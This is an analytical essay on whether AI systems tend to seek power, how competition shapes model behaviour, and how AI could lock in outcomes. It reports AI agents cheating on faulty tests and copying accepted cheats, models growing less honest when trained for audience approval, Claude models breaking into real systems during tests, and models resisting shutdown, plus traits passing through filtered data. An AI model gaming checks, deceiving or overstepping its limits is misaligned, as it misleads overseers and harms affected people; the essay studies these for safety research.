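The last assumption is the furthest from practice, because developers choose rewards for a purpose. If they give the highest reward for switching off on request, an optimal agent will switch off whenever it is asked. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

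The theorem also doesn't directly describe trained systems. A trained network rarely acts optimally, and its goal, if it has one, may not be the reward that its developers used. Rewards determine which behaviour training strengthens, so the resulting network may follow habits that worked in training without comparing end states.

A sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It covers any retargetable decision-maker, meaning one that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some setting, such as its goal. Suppose an agent at the fork looks at only two of the four end states, chosen at random, and takes the better one. It still goes right three times out of four, as does an agent that seeks the lowest reward.

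This makes the result much more general, but also shows that it comes from counting options and doesn't depend on intelligence. Applying it to a trained system would require showing that training is about as likely to point the system at one outcome as at another, whereas developers try hard to make training favour particular outcomes.

The philosopher David Thorstad examined several such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and, according to Tarsney's summary, found that they do little to support fears of a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar case against the theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goal.

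### What random desires would predict

J. Dmitri Gallow makes the same distinction with an example. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to enhance its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

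In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. The agent may care about anything, including how an outcome comes about. If it faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone.

With more options or a series of choices, three biases appear:

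- The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results averages many random values, which partly cancel out, so it is less often the best. In one illustration with three acts, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable 29%.
- It tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will be able to pick either of two prizes if it keeps them, but will certainly pick the first if it changes them. That makes three possible outcomes, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If the values of all three are draws from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of those two with probability 2/3.
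- It tends to choose acts that lead to more choices. If it can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, the first is the best only one time in five, so it usually waits.

The third bias is close to the theorem by Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it doesn't always favour survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires will probably play.

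Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth", but that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds somewhat more support for the thesis. He defines power by the range of results an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals will more likely than not choose the first. It will almost certainly do so if that option expands the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might.

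Tarsney thinks survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow allows an agent to care whether it is alive while nothing happens, which makes these different results. So whether random goals favour survival depends partly on what an agent is allowed to care about.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which can make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-sixth chance.

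| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% chance of an outcome it likes | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, and the one that is hard to please prefers the second. An observer who knew nothing about an agent's goals couldn't predict its choice.

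The prediction is much firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Whatever its goals, such an agent would want to be able to bring about nearly any outcome, unless it was already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. When an agent has many powerful rivals, a bid for power is risky and the possible gains are limited, so instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what the agent will do.

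Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow most firmly defends keeping one's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Even if giving up a goal isn't irrational, a system that plans ahead could still foresee that changing its goal would make its present goal less likely to be achieved, and avoid the change for that reason.

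An AI system is likely to protect itself and gather resources if it plans far ahead, has a goal it can never finish, can gain power easily and faces nobody able to stop it. Competition encourages the first two conditions by rewarding developers for building agents that can manage long, open-ended jobs. But it can also work against the last two, because as long as several developers stay roughly level, their systems can limit one another and none has an easy route to absolute power. That limit disappears if the race ends with one system far ahead.

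### Models trained to win an audience

These arguments concern ideal agents. Researchers have also begun to test how optimisation pressure affects real models, and so far they have found more dishonesty and cheating than power-seeking.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities. Each member read two messages about the same subject, explained what they thought, and chose one.

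El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind them. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or stories for training and a different 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and afterwards used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems. The table shows the results of training with text feedback.

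| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

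Nine of the ten measures rose. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the tables show that the gain is Llama's and the rise is Qwen's. The version of Qwen with that rise gained only 2.4 points.

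El and Zou showed human readers pairs of sales pitches, and the readers preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But Qwen's pitches became less accurate even though they won hardly any more contests, so some of the loss of accuracy may come from the extra training rather than from learning what wins.

The simulated customers also decided before they could try the product. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and a company that trained its model on returns and complaints might get a more honest one. Voters and readers have fewer chances to discover that a message misled them. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that optimising for approval can make a model somewhat less honest when its audience can't check what it is told. It doesn't show that the models developed a drive, because El and Zou didn't test whether they also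 became less honest at other tasks.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies agents that cheat to pass an automated check. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

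Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a particular test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record showed that the system had accepted code from a teammate who cheated, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

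A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats and compared three OpenAI models.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Putting capable agents in a team therefore doesn't inevitably lead them to cheat.

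Catching cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system had accepted anything. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

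Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show agents a method that works. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy, which supports the idea of permission. When Vaid removed the labels but left the cheat and that sentence in place, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 when the labels were there. This supports the idea that agents copy a method that works. Both explanations are probably partly right.

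Neither requires a drive, and the cheating often didn't last. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

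Vaid's agents worked as teammates, so the study doesn't measure the effect of competition. It does show a risk for a developer in a hurry. If a company accepts whatever passes its automated tests and lets its agents learn from a shared record, one bad submission can influence hundreds of others before anyone reads it. It is an open question whether a model later trained on such a record would develop a lasting tendency.

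### Several explanations for one kind of behaviour

The most serious recent cases happened by accident, outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, the company disclosed a fourth case, which its search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers have also found that some models sometimes resist shutdown or oversight.

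An observer might see a drive for power in all of this. But at least three other explanations are possible.

One possibility is a learned habit, which requires no further aim. If breaking into systems or getting past obstacles scored well in training, a model may keep doing it where it makes no sense, just as El and Zou's models kept writing the kind of message that had won.

Role-play is another possible explanation when a model disobeys in a test. Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which an AI disobeys its makers, and a dramatic test may prompt a model to continue such a story. The spread of Bing's Sydney personality shows that models can pick up a character from text. A model that is playing a role can still do damage if it controls real tools.

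A model may also be over-eager, pursuing its assigned task without enough regard for limits its user would want it to respect. This explanation best fits Anthropic's account of the break-ins, since the testers had asked the models to attack computer systems. The false description of the test also helps explain the mistake, although it doesn't excuse the models for ignoring evidence that the systems were real.

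Over-eagerness is close to what Omohundro predicted, because a model that takes extra access to help with a task is pursuing an instrumental goal. His chess robot differs mainly in that its task never ends. An over-eager agent with an hour's work will stop gathering resources after an hour, but an agent told to increase a company's profits for ten years might behave for that whole time much as if it had a drive of its own. The distinction between over-eagerness and such a drive will offer less protection as agents take on longer jobs.

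The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. Developers can treat over-eagerness with clearer limits and training that rewards stopping. They can treat a habit by training the system on cases where the habit isn't rewarded. Removing dramatic wording from a prompt might stop role-play, but it wouldn't affect a drive. If developers mistook a drive for a habit, more training might teach the system to hide the drive.

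### Experiments that could tell them apart

Suppose that, in a test, an agent must analyse some data and finds a password to a larger computer, which its instructions forbid it to use. Researchers first need a version of the test in which the agent often uses the password. They can then change one feature at a time, because the explanations predict different patterns of results.

| Why the agent uses the password | The larger computer is no help with anything | Using it slows this task but helps with later ones | Plain wording replaces a dramatic story | Getting the password takes an unfamiliar method |
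|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental drive | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Intrinsic drive | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Learned habit | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Role-play | May continue | May continue | Stops | May continue |
| Over-eagerness | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |

Real results would be less clear-cut, because a model may have several of these tendencies at once and may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with other resources and tasks, since a drive should show up in many of them. This need not take long, because distinguishing a model that uses the password in 10% of runs from one that uses it in 20% would require about 200 runs of each version.

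A probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, might also help to distinguish a plan to gain resources from a habit. Vaid trained one to recognise when Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence for the permission explanation.

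To find out whether a means can become an end for an AI system, researchers would have to control its training. They could train some copies of a small model on tasks where extra computing power always helps, and others on tasks where it helps only half the time and is penalised otherwise. They would then offer both groups extra computing power in situations where it was plainly useless. If the first group kept taking it, even by methods that never appeared in training, computing power would have become something close to a goal in itself.

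The effect of competition needs to be tested separately. Researchers could repeat El and Zou's experiment with three groups of models: one trained on the winners of head-to-head contests, one on messages that the audience rated highly when judging them individually, and one on messages picked at random. The random group would show how much of the dishonesty comes from extra training alone. If the models trained on highly rated messages made as many false claims as those trained on contest winners, the cause would be training for approval, which a developer with no rivals might also do.

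## Would an outcome fixed early last?

A company with too much power, or a model with a flaw in its behavior, does much less harm if people can still correct the problem a few years later. An outcome fixed early could prevent that correction without lasting for centuries. If safety researchers need ten years to learn how to make very capable systems reliable, and an early arrangement stays in place for fifteen, their findings will go unused for five years. Some of the harm done in that time may be permanent.

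### When a lead widens

The simplest way for power to last would be for the leader to stay ahead. Suppose a developer's capability on some measure doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for AI time horizons, and a follower reaches each level six months after the leader. When the follower has been on this curve for *t* months, the leader has reached 2^((*t* + 6)/3.6) times the starting level and the follower 2^(*t*/3.6) times. The ratio between them is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. It doesn't depend on *t*, so it is the same after ten years as after one. When the follower's models can complete 10-hour tasks, the leader's can complete 32-hour tasks, and when the follower's reach 100 hours, the leader's reach 320.

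The ratio widens only while the leader is growing faster than the follower. That would happen if the leader alone found a way to speed up. If its doubling time fell to 1.8 months while the follower's stayed at 3.6, the ratio would grow from 3.2 to 32 within a year. The follower would then need 18 months, instead of six, to reach the leader's level at that point.

It would also happen if progress sped up for everyone, because the leader would reach each faster stage first. In the next table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and the follower starts six months after the leader.

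| Months since the leader set out | Every doubling takes equally long | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Each takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 3.2 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 96 | 2.0 |

The follower is six months behind in every row and column. The growth in the third column can't continue for long, because it would require an unlimited number of doublings within the first 36 months. Something would slow progress down before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a similar example for economies that grow ever faster. Two economies follow the same path, one unit of time apart, and the leader goes from 20 times the follower's size to about 150 times.

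These ratios depend on what the measure counts. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale exists on which each step means an equal improvement in AI. A developer whose models handle tasks 96 times as long is therefore not 96 times as capable in any general sense, and nobody knows what ratio would be enough to disarm a rival.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Automated research could produce the pattern in the accelerating column. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson describes the process as a loop. A better model does more research work, which adds to the total research effort and leads to a still better model.

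The loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next step. Suppose each doubling of capability multiplies research effort by 1.5. If the next doubling needs 1.35 times as much effort as the last, it will take 1.35/1.5, or 90%, as long. If it needs 1.65 times as much, it will take 10% longer, and the leader's advantage will shrink.

Computing power may be the main obstacle, because researchers have to run experiments and even a thousand extra assistants would have to share the same chips. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strictest version of this objection, since more AI labour has already brought roughly a twofold speed-up. But a shortage could appear later, and some improvements may work only in larger models, which need more chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also lists chip production and the electricity grid as possible limits, although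 the company doesn't expect progress to stall.

The twofold figure comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to other areas.

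Even a real doubling of Anthropic's speed wouldn't widen its lead if OpenAI and Google had sped up equally. But Anthropic seems to think it knows things its rivals don't. It said its cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A lead that never widens could still become permanent if the leader used it to take something its rivals couldn't take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country or company might buy up scarce minerals and chips, file huge numbers of patents, shape regulations, or build solar farms at sea or in space before anyone else could. They compare this to Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons. Russia still has most of that land, though its rulers have changed several times since.

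Russia's expansion took over three centuries, though, and a lead of three to seven months is too short to build much. So Brose's fear that a country behind in AI could never catch up would come true only if the lead widened or robots could build factories extremely fast. Stealing a rival's plans or disabling its data centres would take less time, but could start a war.

### How followers catch up

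The arithmetic so far assumes that a follower gains nothing from the leader's progress. In practice, a follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models, study open-weight models and hire people who know the methods. A follower that is further behind has more to learn from these sources.

Copying can stop a lead from growing even if the leader's own research is faster. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every 1.8 months, and a follower working alone would need 3.6. Without copying, the gap between them grows by one doubling every 3.6 months. If the follower also copies enough each month to close 20% of the gap, measured in doublings, the gap settles at about 1.4 doublings. At that point copying makes up for the follower's slower research, and the leader stays about 2.6 times as capable. If copying closes only 5% of the gap each month, the gap settles at about 5.6 doublings, and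 the leader stays about 47 times as capable.

Chinese developers have used distillation and stayed within months of the leaders, which is some evidence that copying has so far been enough to stop the leaders from pulling away. Leaders can make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did for safety reasons with Mythos Preview. A company that did this to protect its lead would lose revenue, and rivals could still steal the weights, but it might be worthwhile if the model was more valuable for research than as a product.

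Governments can also make it harder to catch up. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule closes off a way for these companies to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

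If Moonshot released a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the extra three months would put it behind by a further factor of about 1.8. That setback would be serious but far from permanent. Chinese chipmakers would also have more customers, and so more reason to improve. The latest comparison of Chinese and American models dates from two weeks after the rule took effect, which is too soon to show any result.

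### Values that could outlast their authors

A leader that kept power for decades might still change its mind. Kings die, parties split, and later generations reinterpret what the founders wrote. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence could remove these sources of change, allowing an institution to pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

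Their argument starts with storage. Suppose a stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. With three copies and a majority vote, an error requires at least two copies to flip in the same year, which has a 0.03% chance. With five copies the chance is about one in 100,000, and each further pair of copies cuts it by another factor of about 30. These figures assume the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

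People can interpret a text differently even if it is perfectly preserved, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI that understands the values, not just a description of them. If someone later asked whether a new voting system counted as "preserving democracy", the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask it. To guard against a slanted explanation, the institution could give several copies different summaries and compare their answers.

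The institution would also need staff that stayed loyal. An AI system that learns on the job might slowly change its aims, but the institution could regularly reset it to an earlier state. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replaces its AI workers with fresh copies. In jobs that need long experience, less experienced copies could check the work of more experienced ones. An institution very afraid of change could ban the philosophical questions that might cause it.

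MacAskill and Moorhouse write that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building its terms into their automated armies, or by giving an independent AI system the power to enforce it. Such a treaty could prevent a war, but it could also stay in force after both sides came to regret it.

Finally, the institution would have to protect itself from everyone else. In the most extreme case, a separate loyal AI system would watch each person. By one rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than the average person in the world earns. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall below $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

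The three writers make clear that they are arguing about what is possible. They are more confident about storage and defence than about preventing AI systems from drifting. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could settle the future for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

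### Why regimes fall

Most regimes have ended for reasons other than errors in copying their principles. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they didn't age, which suggests that rivals and revolts remove most of them well before they would die of old age.

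The reply is that AI could also deal with rivals and revolts. Generals couldn't lead a coup if the army consisted of loyal machines, and nobody could invade a world government from outside. But this assumes that one institution, or an alliance of most of the world's powers, already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Nobody is close to that when several developers are a few months apart. In that situation, exact copying would make each side's values more stable but wouldn't protect any side from the others.

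Majority voting among copies of one model corrects errors that occur independently, but not flaws that all the copies share. An attacker who finds an instruction that misleads one copy can mislead them all. An institution could use several different models to make a shared flaw less likely, but this would make exact agreement about values harder. Finnveden and colleagues see computer security in a highly centralised world as their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

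They also have a more general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has a 1% chance each year of entering a state that it can never leave, the chance that it has entered one by then reaches one half after 69 years and keeps rising. A smaller yearly chance leads to the same result over a longer period. But the yearly chance might fall towards zero as people learn to avoid such states, in which case lock-in might never happen.

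A regime can use AI to preserve its values only if it knows how to give AI systems those values reliably. A dominant regime could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors, but the winner of a race that outruns safety work might have no reliable method at all. If so, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned systems would probably end up in charge. Those systems could presumably preserve their own aims by the same kind of copying, so the outcome might last even though nobody had chosen it.

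### Are inferior designs really hard to replace?

The evidence that technical designs can become locked in comes mostly from economic history, and some of it is weaker than it looks. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists had kept using it even though August Dvorak's later layout was better.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the case in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the most favourable evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from a wartime US Navy study in which Dvorak was probably involved. A government-sponsored test in 1956 found that retraining typists on it wasn't worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis later disputed the story that VHS video recorders beat a better rival, Sony's Betamax. VHS tapes could record for longer, which buyers wanted, and Betamax lost despite reaching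 the market first.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that some choices turn out badly, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with one that people could profitably have avoided with what they knew at the time. If a better design is worth the cost of switching, they argue, somebody can make money by organising the switch.

This is a good argument against assuming that deep learning will stay dominant whatever competes with it. It is less reassuring about safety, because a safer AI design may mostly protect people other than its buyer, whereas the buyer of a faster keyboard gets the benefit. The main danger is also that developers could choose sensibly on today's evidence and discover in ten years that another design would have been much easier to control. Economists need not call that a market failure, but society would still have to pay for the switch or live with the danger.

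AI systems now do much of the work of improving the existing design. Anthropic regularly tests how much faster its models can make a small AI training program. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast. In another test, the company asked models for a better next step at 129 points where its researchers had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. People still choose which problems matter and which results to trust.

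This kind of help could strengthen the established design, because models do best where they have existing code, clear tests and many small improvements to make. It could also make alternatives easier to explore, and shorten the work of rewriting software for a new design from years to weeks. The effect will depend largely on what developers ask for, and a company trying to beat a rival's next release will probably ask for a better version of what it already has.

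### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence its successors through the data it produces for them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a strange case of this, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with several models:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
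2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says "cat".

A person reading the numbers would see nothing about animals, so filtering the data for suspicious content wouldn't prevent the transfer.

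Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to a model's weights without changing the weights themselves, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standard text placed before each conversation. A student model that had learned to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when this text was the same as in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left it out, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

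Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion that LoRA itself is responsible. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. Students whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, while those with the smallest LoRA correction did so 87% of the time. But other ways of restricting how much a model changes had a similar effect, as did more training data. In these experiments, such restrictions made models more open to hidden influences, although developers might expect them to offer protection.

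The transfer is much weaker between unrelated models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models that differed in known ways. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models started with different weights and saw their original training data in a different order, 19% of students had a stronger preference than any in the comparison group, with a typical increase of 0.8 percentage points.

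The experiments also concern very simple traits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the original method worked in only one of four models tested and failed to transfer a more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans". *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that handle images as well as text, but again for preferences such as a favourite animal.

To be locked in, a trait would have to survive many generations of models. If each generation passed on 80% of the trait's strength, about a third would remain after five generations, unless training or customers kept strengthening it. A developer could also start again from a different base model, which would remove most of the effect, judging by Tang and colleagues' evidence.

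Ordinary text may pass traits to a wider range of models than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model answered everyday requests and researchers removed every visible reference to its preference. Models of other families still picked up the preference, though careful readers could later find faint traces of it in the answers. If this happens in commercial training, distillation would have mixed effects on lock-in, because it helps followers catch up with the leader, which makes power harder to keep, but may also spread the leader's values to its rivals.

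### When models and users learn from each other

AI models learn from people, who increasingly learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this can fix a false belief in place. In their model, users each gather evidence about some unknown quantity and tell an AI system what they believe. The system combines their beliefs and reports the result. The users treat this report as independent evidence even though it already includes their beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their increased confidence back to the system.

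Suppose the system gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and users give the system's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 users, confidence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ each time beliefs pass from users to the system and back. If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest evidence outweigh all later evidence. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are just above 0.1. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

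A system with more users would normally give each of them less weight, so having millions of users would not make lock-in certain. If the system averaged their beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the threshold would depend only on λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking and AI systems with their own sources of knowledge would work against the loop.

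They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, on four contested questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each copy played a person with an opinion on the question, and another copy played an expert who knew only what the group believed. Over 200 rounds of consultation, opinions on all four questions moved close to one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and such evidence might have changed their minds.

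Results from real conversations were less consistent. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between people and OpenAI's models, mainly to measure how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Over a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Other changes around the same dates might explain the pattern, and less varied conversation does not show that any belief has become impossible to change.

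Training could entrench opinions more directly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that a system trained to satisfy someone's initial preferences may have an incentive to keep those preferences as they are. If a man already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he likes, its best policy is to keep showing them to him. A system that instead tries to satisfy his preferences as they change may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The researchers compared eight ways to define such a system's goal and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be very useful.

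## Can rivals agree to slow down?

Developers that can watch one another and adjust their pace have a reason to hold back, because if one speeds up, its rivals can speed up too. Two models from 2026 give conditions under which holding back is worthwhile.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (one unit of capability per unit of time). A safety threshold marks how much capability people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, both face the same hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

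Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose a firm's profit grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, with each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, with each unit of its rival's. The threshold rises at half the firms' full speed, and the hazard is the same no matter how far the leading firm is above it.

If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both stay exactly on the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, without danger. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, so both firms do better by pacing if the hazard is above 0.5.

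A leader whose rival will race regardless has a harder choice. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up 2 × ½ = 1 in growth and removes the danger only while it stays in front. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1. The two boundaries separate three regimes.

| Hazard rate | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
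| Above 1 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in a stag hunt. If they discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing together forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40 times a firm's current rate of profit, while racing together is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345 times that rate. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither can make that happen alone.

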